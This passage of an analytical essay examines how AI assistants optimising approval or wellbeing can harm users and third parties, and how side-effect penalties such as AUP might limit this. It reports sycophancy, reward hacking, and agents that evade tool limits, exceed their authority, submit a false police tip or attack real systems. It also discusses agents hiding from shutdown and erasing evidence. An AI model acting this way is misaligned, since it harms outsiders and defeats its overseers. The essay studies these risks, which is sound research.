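OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday night, two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's written instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version.

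OpenAI traced the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

Before release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though they mostly worried about its tone. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the metrics are good.

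In its first statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Williams and colleagues had simulated this mechanism, and here it appeared in a product with real users. The episode doesn't clearly confirm their result, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also didn't report how many people acted on the encouragement during those few days.

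### The other person in the quarrel

Flattery can also hurt third parties. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or something illegal.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as lying or irresponsibility. When a model took a clear position on a statement, it endorsed the conduct 47% of the time.

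To test the effects of this flattery, the researchers asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half were assigned a flattering chatbot and half one that was readier to disagree. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Among 804 people who only read about an invented dispute and an AI's response to it, the differences were 62% and 28%. The effects were therefore much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is also the more realistic setting.

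The flattering answers mentioned the other person and considered their point of view less often. Participants nevertheless rated these answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The person who didn't get an apology can't rate the answers, so a company that watches its ratings and returning users has a reason to keep the flattery.

Participants reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The study also compared two styles of chatbot, so the results don't show whether the flattering one left people less willing to make peace than they would have been without any chatbot. The models date from 2025 or earlier. But the harm is the same kind that Jake suffered, because it falls on someone outside the conversation, and none of these chatbots needed a wellbeing objective to cause it.

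### Advice that people follow

Flattery from chatbots matters more if people act on what chatbots tell them. In a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships. *Tailored to you* (2026) says that participants reported following the AI's advice. According to Anderson and colleagues, following it did not improve their wellbeing.

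The advice may still have been good, since a useful tip about a job application might never show up in a score for general wellbeing. But the result is evidence against treating a satisfied, obedient user as a sign that an assistant is doing good. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons, so people don't simply do as they are told. An assistant trying to get Frank out of the house would need a decent argument, such as that he needs a hobby.

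The cases most like an absorbing hobby come from journalists. Anderson and colleagues recount a 2025 TechCrunch article about a user whose speculative late-night chat with a chatbot grew over several days into an all-consuming project. The chatbot kept adding to the sense of progress and urgency, while the user slept and ate worse and lost touch with ordinary life. When the user asked for a sanity check or admitted to being stressed, the chatbot worked this into the story, so the conversation didn't slow down.

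Two reports in the magazine Futurism, which Anderson and colleagues also draw on, describe people who relied on a chatbot more and more over weeks, withdrew from others, lost sleep and developed grand ideas about themselves. In some cases a spouse or friend called emergency services, and the person was hospitalised against their will or jailed. Relatives who read the conversations found ordinary supportive phrases that the user had taken as confirmation.

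These accounts have no comparison group. People who are becoming manic also sleep less and look for company late at night, so the crisis may have begun before the chatbot conversations did. The accounts are better evidence of how the chatbots answered than of what caused the breakdowns, and they don't show how common such cases are.

Like these users, Frank becomes absorbed in his planning, hides it from his family and has a tireless companion to help him. But by the robot's measurements Frank gets better, while these users got worse. A robot with a wellbeing objective would have had a reason to stop as soon as its user missed a few meals. A missed meal did not affect the score of a chatbot trained on approval, as long as the user enjoyed the conversation.

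### A mode trained for wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues want to change that score. They propose that every provider offer at least one widely available mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would have to switch it on, and could choose among a *concierge*, which carries out requests, a *collaborator*, which thinks a problem through with them, and a *coach*, which challenges them. A coach that disagreed would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

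The provider would send willing users a questionnaire days or weeks later. It might cover regret and progress towards their goals, or use an established measure such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The assistant would also watch for signs of growing trouble over many conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, increasing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. It could then slow down, tell the user what it had noticed, and suggest outside help if things got worse. In the TechCrunch case, this would have given the chatbot several chances to stop encouraging the user.

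Training on distant outcomes requires a way around the credit-assignment problem. The suggestion that takes the least effort is to score single replies for habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. The one that takes the most is to have people compare whole conversations and prefer those that left the user with less regret. In between, a separate model could learn to predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation, and the assistant could be rewarded whenever the prediction improves.

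Done properly, rewarding improvements doesn't lead the AI therapist to repeat one-minute exercises forever. If an exercise raises a patient's predicted outcome from 40 to 55, the assistant earns 15 points. Ignoring any discount for delay, repeating the exercise without further progress earns nothing, and if the patient slips back to 40, the assistant loses the 15 points. Anderson and colleagues note that this method, called *potential-based shaping*, spreads a late reward over earlier steps without creating a new best strategy. It also doesn't remove an existing one, so if burglary was the best plan for the long-run score, it still is.

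*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* is a position paper that argues for the mode without building one and answers four objections.

One objection is that training on people's immediate preferences is the right default because it produces assistants that most people find pleasant, whereas a wellbeing objective could make them intrusive and preachy. Anderson and colleagues reply that they would keep the default and only add an option. That suits people who want a chatbot to fix their spreadsheet. It helps less with someone who is on their fourth night of working on what they believe is a world-changing discovery, because they are unlikely to go into the settings and ask for a coach.

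Another objection is that long-run wellbeing is too hard to measure and that trying would require surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that it is hard, and want to collect as little data as possible, from volunteers. They add that companies already train on stand-ins such as engagement, which affect people's lives in the long run without anyone checking how. That is fair, but volunteers who answer a survey a month later may differ from those who don't, who probably include the worst-affected users.

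A coach risks being paternalistic because any measure of wellbeing contains values that some users reject, and the coach can push those users towards them. As safeguards, Anderson and colleagues propose that users have a choice, that the coach give its reasons, and that users can overrule it. They concede that default settings and labels would still steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to check those as well.

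Finally, some developers would rather leave training alone and add warnings, menus and better written instructions to the product. Anderson and colleagues think these additions would keep conflicting with the model's training if that training favours approval. OpenAI's experience gives this view some support, because its new instructions on the Sunday night reduced much of the damage but the company still restored the old model.

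### Would it plan the burglary?

The four plans for the retired burglar can show the effect of changing the objective. Suppose he is chatting with an assistant that can also suggest a fifth activity, staying in his armchair and reminiscing with it about old jobs. The approval column shows how he would rate each suggestion out of 10 on the spot.

| Plan | Approval now | Expected health gain | Harms others? |
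|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 3 | 3.0 | No |
| Walking group | 4 | 4.8 | No |
| Lock-picking club | 7 | 7.0 | No |
| Real burglary | 8 | 9.0 | Yes |
| Reminiscing in the armchair | 9 | 0.0 | No |

In this example, an assistant that maximises approval tells the former burglar what a legend he was and leaves him in his armchair. His health doesn't improve, but he doesn't steal Jake's jewels. An assistant that maximises his long-run health doesn't flatter him, but it encourages the burglary because sitting in the armchair does nothing for his health.

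The follow-up survey wouldn't measure the harm to Jake, because the provider surveys only its user, the burglar. A month later, the burglar reports that he feels alive, regrets nothing and has made excellent progress towards his goals. The burglar's right to overrule the assistant doesn't help Jake either, because the burglar doesn't want to use it.

Anderson and colleagues recognise that an objective for one person leaves out everyone else, and their proposal includes constraints for harms to others. With a working constraint, the assistant would choose the lock-picking club, which scores 7.0. But they say little about how an assistant would recognise such a harm. Their discussion of other people mostly covers polarisation, shared facts and unfair treatment of groups, rather than harm to one person such as Jake. They also recommend balancing several objectives against one another, which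 is weaker than a constraint. If the assistant deducts only one point for Jake's loss, the burglary still scores 8.0, higher than the club's 7.0.

Some parts of the proposal would protect Jake indirectly. The mode would reward inviting a user to take another person's perspective, which the flattering chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' study neglected to do. Anderson and colleagues also cite research that links attention to others with higher wellbeing, so an assistant that aimed only to raise its user's wellbeing score would often have a reason to encourage kindness. But these are tendencies across many people, and they may not hold for Frank, who is fond of very few people.

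The mode would do the most good where a project harms the person who enjoys it, as in the TechCrunch case, and the least where the project suits the user but is bad for other people. A current model's safety training would probably stop it from proposing a burglary under either objective. That leaves legal projects that are bad for others, such as the old racer's motorcycle. A model trained on a health score might encourage the motorcycle, while a model trained on approval might never have suggested it.

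### Agents that keep going

A developer can give an assistant a wellbeing objective without training it on wellbeing. Hunter could write "improve my father's health" into the instructions of an ordinary AI agent and connect it to Frank's step counter. The agent would see which suggestions worked and make more like them.

Pan (2026) studied loops of this kind in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*. In one experiment, a language model had to attract attention on Twitter and could see how its earlier posts had done. Its posts became more engaging and more toxic over successive rounds, and telling it to avoid toxic posts did not solve the problem. In another experiment, an agent had to pay an invoice from an account that held too little money. After the error message, it moved money from the user's other accounts without asking. Agents took more unsafe actions as they tried to work around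 more errors.

Pan calls this *in-context reward hacking*. The model is no longer being trained, but each round of feedback gives it another chance to improve its score, and the side effects grow too. A coach that tries gardening, then hikes, then locks, and keeps whatever gets Frank moving would be in such a loop. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Claude 3 models, which are now several generations old. Within the Claude 3 family, the larger models did worse, so greater ability alone did not fix the problem at that time.

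Pan's dissertation also contains a more hopeful result, from a set of 134 text adventures called Machiavelli. Agents trained to maximise their points behaved less morally, and with less concern for other characters' wellbeing, than agents that chose actions at random. But simple measures improved their conduct without lowering their scores much. In one game, an agent could earn an achievement by killing a character called Renfrew. It recognised the winning move but did not take it because it had instructions to behave ethically.

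More recent cases involve real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form they should have left alone, got round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade limits on their own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

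The company classes most of this as "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes persistence as working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task can't be completed as given. The robot in the film persists in much the same way, trying another method whenever Frank refuses one.

The best-known incident fits this description less well. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street, although the page contained no description. The tip went into the spam folder, and no investigator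 received it. The model had no restriction to work around. It filled in the form because that was a reasonable example of a task, and it took no account of the people who read the tips.

The instructions for that job had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they hadn't forbidden submitting forms. Arguably, a false lead in a murder case is destructive and the model should have understood that. Either way, the designers had written a sensible list of harms and the model did something harmful that the list didn't clearly cover, as Marklund and colleagues would predict.

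More serious incidents came from tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

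In its September assessment of other incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic reported that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given, though in some cases they tried to end the task. They didn't hide what they had done. When researchers edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

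Frank's robot is narrow in the same way, with no plan beyond Frank's health. But in the Claude incidents, the harm never made a user's life better. The harmful acts, such as sending the Philadelphia police a false tip, also weren't things the users had long wanted to do. The incidents show that a capable model can pursue a narrow task at the expense of outsiders, but not that it would discover a person's old passions and use them.

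The agents also crossed boundaries that a monitor can look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches tests in real time. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a program wouldn't block a health coach from recommending an evening walk past a rich man's house, because the recommendation crosses no boundary of this kind.

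## Can a penalty on side effects bound the strategy?

A monitor can only block actions that someone has thought to describe in advance. Researchers who study side effects have looked for a method that needs no such description. They give the assistant an *impact measure*, a number for how much an action changes the world, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward:

total reward = task reward − λ × impact

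λ (lambda) sets the price of one unit of impact. If λ is zero, the assistant ignores its side effects, and if λ is high enough, it does nothing at all. The hope is that some price in between would keep Frank's robot from robbing Jake even though nobody had ever mentioned jewels to it.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why penalizing irreversible changes can work better than banning them. An agent crossing a room may break a vase in its way, and an agent making an omelette breaks eggs. Neither can undo the damage, so a ban would rule out the omelette too. A penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette, because avoiding the vase takes only a few extra steps, while avoiding broken eggs means making no omelette.

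The designer still has to choose a *baseline* (the course of events to compare the assistant's behaviour with) and a way to measure how far the world has moved from it.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the world as it was at the start. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a tiny simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten, so with two of the three measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt. They call this *interference*. A care robot with the same baseline would have a reason to stop Jake from selling his own jewels.

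An *inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that baseline, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. With many versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

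*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this with a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and takes everything earlier as given. The agent is penalized only once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking the vase afterwards.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. The designer therefore has to compare two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing more, one after the action and one after inaction. Krakovna and colleagues call these simulations *inaction rollouts*.

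### Measuring the change

One could measure impact by how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But that penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more for free. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of its own reach:

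impact = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(Reach(*s*′; *x*) − Reach(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S* of possible states, of which there are |*S*|. Reach(*s*; *x*) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest case it is γ raised to the number of steps on the quickest route, where γ is a discount just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away scores about 0.97, and a state the agent can no longer reach scores 0. Because of the "max", only losses in reachability count toward the penalty.

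Suppose there are ten possible states and the number of steps doesn't matter (γ = 1). An action that puts four of them permanently out of reach has an impact of 0.4, and one that puts eight out of reach has an impact of 0.8.

This measure may hardly register a theft, because it depends on which states the robot can reach, not which ones Jake can. As long as the robot could carry the jewels back to Jake's house, it can still reach the states in which he has them, and with γ = 1 the impact is zero. In the film, the jewels end up under the tomato plants, so someone could still return them.

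*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent its real task and also a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, which it doesn't pursue. For each one, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under *R*ᵢ if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best. Turner and colleagues compare this with the action of doing nothing, written ∅:

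penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

They divide the penalty by a scale, usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

where *R* is the reward for the real task. For example, suppose there are three auxiliary goals, on which an idle agent could still earn 10, 6 and 4 points. After some action it could earn 10, 1 and 7. The penalty is 0 + 5 + 3 = 8, the scale is 20, and the agent loses λ × 0.4.

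The vertical bars mean that the penalty is the same for a gain in ability as for an equal loss. Penalizing gains matters when, for example, someone is about to switch the agent off. If the agent hides, it can achieve far more than it could after a shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary rewards at random, and in one test world five were enough. Their explanation is that the ability to reach one goal usually goes with the ability to reach others. A broken machine gets in the way of almost any goal in a factory, so nobody needs to guess the right goal to protect the machine.

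### Tests in simulated worlds

These ideas date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers first tested them in grids of a few dozen states. Turner and colleagues ran five such tests, comparing AUP with an ordinary learning agent and with the earlier form of relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline.

| What the agent should not do | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
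| Push a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bump into a person walking about | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disable its own off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescue a vase, then put it back to break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

They expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The full AUP agent had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without one failed the off-switch test because it didn't look far enough ahead.

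The tests also showed that too high a penalty, with λ above 1, kept the agent from ever finishing its task. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the whole scale, and the net reward was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests, with billions of possible states. It is based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread far. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli gave an agent tasks such as building grey cells in marked places, and scored side effects by how much it disturbed green patterns that its reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived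 from random exploration.

In the world with the most spontaneous change, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward that the same learning method earned without a penalty, and caused 39% of the side effects. On an easier building task, it caused 28%. But it cut side effects by only a quarter when the task was to remove red cells, and it earned less reward than the unpenalised agent in a world crowded with green patterns. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

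It is impressive that such an uninformative penalty worked at all. But the agent could damage the fragile green patterns directly, and none of the patterns had an owner or could act on its advice.

### Side effects in language-model agents

Language-model agents work with emails, files and calendars, and nobody can list every state an office could be in. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly dealt with these agents' side effects by testing for them.

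*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks, such as answering a customer's email about an outage. A program compared every change the agent made with a list of changes the user had authorised. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made at least one unauthorised change, such as commenting on a related internal ticket. Even among successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of the errors occurred when a request was ambiguous and the model guessed, although its instructions told it to ask. When the request was clear, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

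*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found a similar rate, 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority about as often when doing so directly harmed safety or privacy as when it didn't. This suggests they were not weighing the harm. An impact penalty should make them weigh it. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks with a tempting shortcut. At least one run succeeded without overstepping on 86.18% of them, so agents can do most of these tasks within their authority.

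These tests compare an agent's actions with a list of permissions, not with what would have happened otherwise. A health coach that only talks doesn't change files or send emails, so it would stay within these permissions whatever it recommended.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) comes closer to Jake's situation. Agents could do one another favours, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success of those who asked fell by the same amount. In an alternative approach, agents received automatic reports of errors that their earlier actions had caused elsewhere. This seemed to help them keep granting favours, but more safely.

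That penalty applied to a known kind of harm. A general penalty needs a way to recognise side effects, and language models are still poor at this. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests AI judges on long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of bad side effects, and every other judge did worse on side effects. Some judges may have detected a problem but put it in another category, which would be enough to stop an agent but not to estimate the damage.

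### The price of a burglary

The retired burglar's assistant shows what choosing λ involves. Suppose someone has managed to give each of the four plans an impact score: 1 for gardening, 1 for the walking group, 2 for the lock-picking club and 10 for the burglary. The table shows each plan's expected health gain minus λ times its impact score. For doing nothing, this is 0, because it has no benefit and no impact.

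| λ | Gardening | Walking group | Lock-picking club | Real burglary | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 9.0 | Burglary |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 | Burglary |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −1.0 | Club |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | −21.0 | Walking group |
| 5 | −2.0 | −0.2 | −3.0 | −41.0 | Nothing |

The choice changes wherever two plans tie:

- Burglary and club: 9 − 10λ = 7 − 2λ, so λ = 0.25
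- Club and walking group: 7 − 2λ = 4.8 − λ, so λ = 2.2
- Walking group and nothing: 4.8 − λ = 0, so λ = 4.8

The assistant therefore picks the burglary below 0.25, the club from 0.25 to 2.2, the walking group from 2.2 to 4.8, and nothing above 4.8. It never picks gardening, which has the same impact as the walking group but does less good.

A designer who wants the assistant to choose the club can set λ anywhere in a wide range, since the highest value that works is almost nine times the lowest. But raising λ beyond 2.2 as a precaution only makes the burglar less healthy, because Jake is no safer if the burglar joins the walking group or stays in his armchair than if he joins the club.

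The room also depends on the burglary's score of 10. Because jewels are small, a measure that mostly counted physical changes might give the burglary a 2, the same as the club, and the club could then never win. Suppose the designer starts with λ at 5 and lowers it one unit at a time until the assistant does something useful. At 5 it does nothing. At 4 the burglary scores 1.0, the walking group 0.8 and the club −1.0, so the assistant goes straight from doing nothing to robbing Jake. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that tuning may lead straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

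A big enough benefit can also outweigh any fixed penalty. If the burglary were expected to add 30 points of health instead of 9, the assistant would choose it for any λ below 2.8, even with the original impact score of 10. At 2.8 and above, the walking group scores higher than the club, so the assistant would not choose the club at any λ.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents and adjusts λ automatically. Several weaker models score each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a safe default. Overman and Bayati prove that the agent always chooses the default once λ exceeds a threshold, which is the largest ratio of extra benefit to penalty among all the actions. For the four plans these ratios are 3.0, 4.8, 3.5 and 0.9, so the threshold is 4.8, as in the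 example.

After each action, the method updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. In 100-step runs of one text adventure from the Machiavelli set, an agent without a penalty committed ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With α at 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same, at 55.5. With α at 5%, the rate was 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5.

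For the burglar, let η be 0.3, α be 5% and λ start at 0.2, with one choice of activity a week. In the first week the assistant picks the burglary. The loss raises λ by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, to 0.485, and the assistant switches to the club. Each harmless week then lowers λ by 0.015. After sixteen harmless weeks, λ is below 0.25 and the assistant picks the burglary again. From then on it picks the burglary every twentieth week, which is 5% of the time, the limit set by α.

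Such a rate might be acceptable for rude emails but not for burglaries. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to rare catastrophes. With α at zero, λ would never come down, and there would be no more burglaries after the first. Either way, someone has to report the loss. If Jake doesn't know that an assistant was involved, λ keeps falling. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that third parties were rarely notified or given a way to challenge what an agent did, even when its effects on them were clearly visible.

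### When the patient is supposed to change

Most tests of impact measures involve a small task in a world that should otherwise stay the same. Lindner and colleagues point out that penalising change makes sense if people have already arranged the world to suit them. But Frank's condition at the start of the film suits nobody. If the robot succeeds, he will sleep, walk, remember and plan differently, and a measure that counts all change will penalise his recovery.

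In the four-plan example, suppose each point of health gained also counts as a point of impact. The impact scores rise to 4 for gardening, 5.8 for the walking group, 9 for the club and 19 for the burglary. The club now wins only for λ between 0.2 and about 0.69. Above 0.83 the assistant does nothing, even at a λ of 1, which used to select the club.

One fix is to penalise only losses, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalising every difference can hinder desirable change, but in their tests, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch under the inaction baseline. A better impact measure for a care robot would leave out the user's health, which the objective already covers, and still penalise other changes in both directions. The designer would have to decide which changes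 in Frank count as changes in health, which would include his new energy but probably not his new secrecy towards his children.

### When the user does the harm

An assistant that only talks has almost no direct impact, because someone else commits the burglary weeks after it speaks. If the impact measure covers only what the assistant says, all four plans have about the same impact, say 1. The burglary plan then scores highest for every λ up to 9, and above that the assistant does nothing, so no value of λ makes it choose the club.

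Inaction rollouts should help because they include later events. But the simulation has to predict what Frank will do with the suggestion, and it assumes that the assistant says nothing more after making it. Lindner and colleagues criticise this assumption with the example of an agent that can jump but cannot plan its landing. In Frank's case, the assumption makes the burglary look harmless, because after a single suggestion he would probably lose track of the plan and go back to his armchair. The same is true of each later suggestion, so the assistant could help him all the way to Jake's safe without any step incurring a large penalty.

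Lindner and colleagues propose simulating what the agent would actually do afterward. The rollout would then include the whole plan, including the assistant's later help, and the first suggestion would be penalized for the theft. This needs a good model of Frank, and a poor one could err in either direction. If it overestimates his interest in crime, the assistant will avoid mentioning locks at all. In 2020, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* still listed the side effects of recommender and decision-support systems, which also work through other people's choices, as a topic for future research.

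How much of the harm to attribute to the assistant depends on how harm is defined. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives two definitions. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it. On the causal account, a decision harms someone if it is a cause of the harm. If Frank would have robbed Jake anyway, the robot did no harm on the counterfactual account, but it might have on the causal account, since it helped open the safe. An impact measure with an inaction baseline follows the counterfactual account, so it doesn't penalize the robot for damage its user would have done alone.

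### When the user steals anyway

Frank was already stealing from the knick-knack shop before the robot got involved, so an accurate inaction baseline includes such thefts. When the robot brings him the sculpture he left behind, the shop may lose only what he would have taken on his next visit, in which case the measured impact is close to zero.

Suppose this expected pilfering accounts for 3 of the burglary's 10 points, because Frank would be too busy with Jake's safe to visit the shop. The burglary's impact is then 7, and it ties with the club when 9 − 7λ = 7 − 2λ, at λ = 0.4. A designer who had set λ at 0.3 and thought this protected Jake would be wrong. If the measure penalizes change in either direction, it also discourages reform, because a club that kept Frank out of the shop would have a bigger impact than one that didn't change his habits.

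The stepwise baseline makes this worse over time because it includes everything that has already happened. Once the assistant has revived Frank's interest in burglary, its later actions are compared with a baseline in which Frank already wants to burgle.

Krakovna and colleagues found a similar flaw in a simpler case, where an agent drives a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling the coffee itself. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, and Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a baseline policy known to be safe. For Frank, the baseline might be that he gets ordinary meals, walks and medicine and nobody steals anything. This would restore the full penalty for the burglary and stop penalising the robot for keeping him from stealing. It would also avoid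 treating a patient's neglect as normal. But someone would have to write down what decent care looks like, and the penalty was supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

### When the robot covers its tracks

Lindner and colleagues describe offsetting as covering up one's tracks and argue that it is sometimes welcome. For example, an agent that goes shopping has to open the front door, and it should close the door behind it so the wind doesn't knock over a vase. Frank's robot would offset in a welcome way if it returned the jewels.

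Other kinds of offsetting would be worse than the original change. If the robot earned its reward from a single memory test, an inaction baseline would give it a reason to let Frank decline again afterwards, just as the agent in the earlier test put the vase back on the belt. A penalty on lasting change could also give the robot a reason to have its memory wiped, besides keeping Frank out of prison, because a world without evidence, arrests or a trial would be more like the one in which it never acted.

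Suppose these consequences make up 4 of the burglary's 10 points. If the assistant plans to erase the evidence, the impact falls to 6, and the burglary scores higher than the club for any λ below 0.5 instead of 0.25, even though Jake is no better off.

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, including the incentive to return the jewels. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible. Lindner and colleagues discuss a related proposal that allows all offsetting but keeps rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains done. That would protect Frank's recovery, because the robot would be rewarded for each day he stayed well. But it would give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off, and it would do nothing about the evidence.

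Their own suggestion is to use a causal diagram and let the agent undo anything except what follows from achieving its goal. Frank's better health follows from the goal, so the robot may not undo it. The evidence follows from the burglary, which was only a means, so the rule allows wiping the memory just as it allows closing the front door. The rule also works only for tasks with a definite end, which care doesn't have.

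AUP has an unexpected advantage here because it penalizes the robot for changes in its own abilities. A robot with no memory can achieve very little, so a complete wipe would incur a large penalty. The penalty for deleting one incriminating recording would be much smaller. *POLAR* (2026) rates each action a language-model agent takes with its software tools on a scale of reversibility, and a filter that blocked irreversible deletions would prevent both the wipe and the single deletion. Neither method would clearly stop the robot from persuading Frank to press the button himself.

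### Counting Jake instead

All these measures use the amount of change as a stand-in for harm, but a small change can do more harm than a large one. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might release a little poison rather than a lot of oxygen. What matters for Jake is how he fares, and a designer can put that into the reward directly.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this by adding a term when the agent finishes its task:

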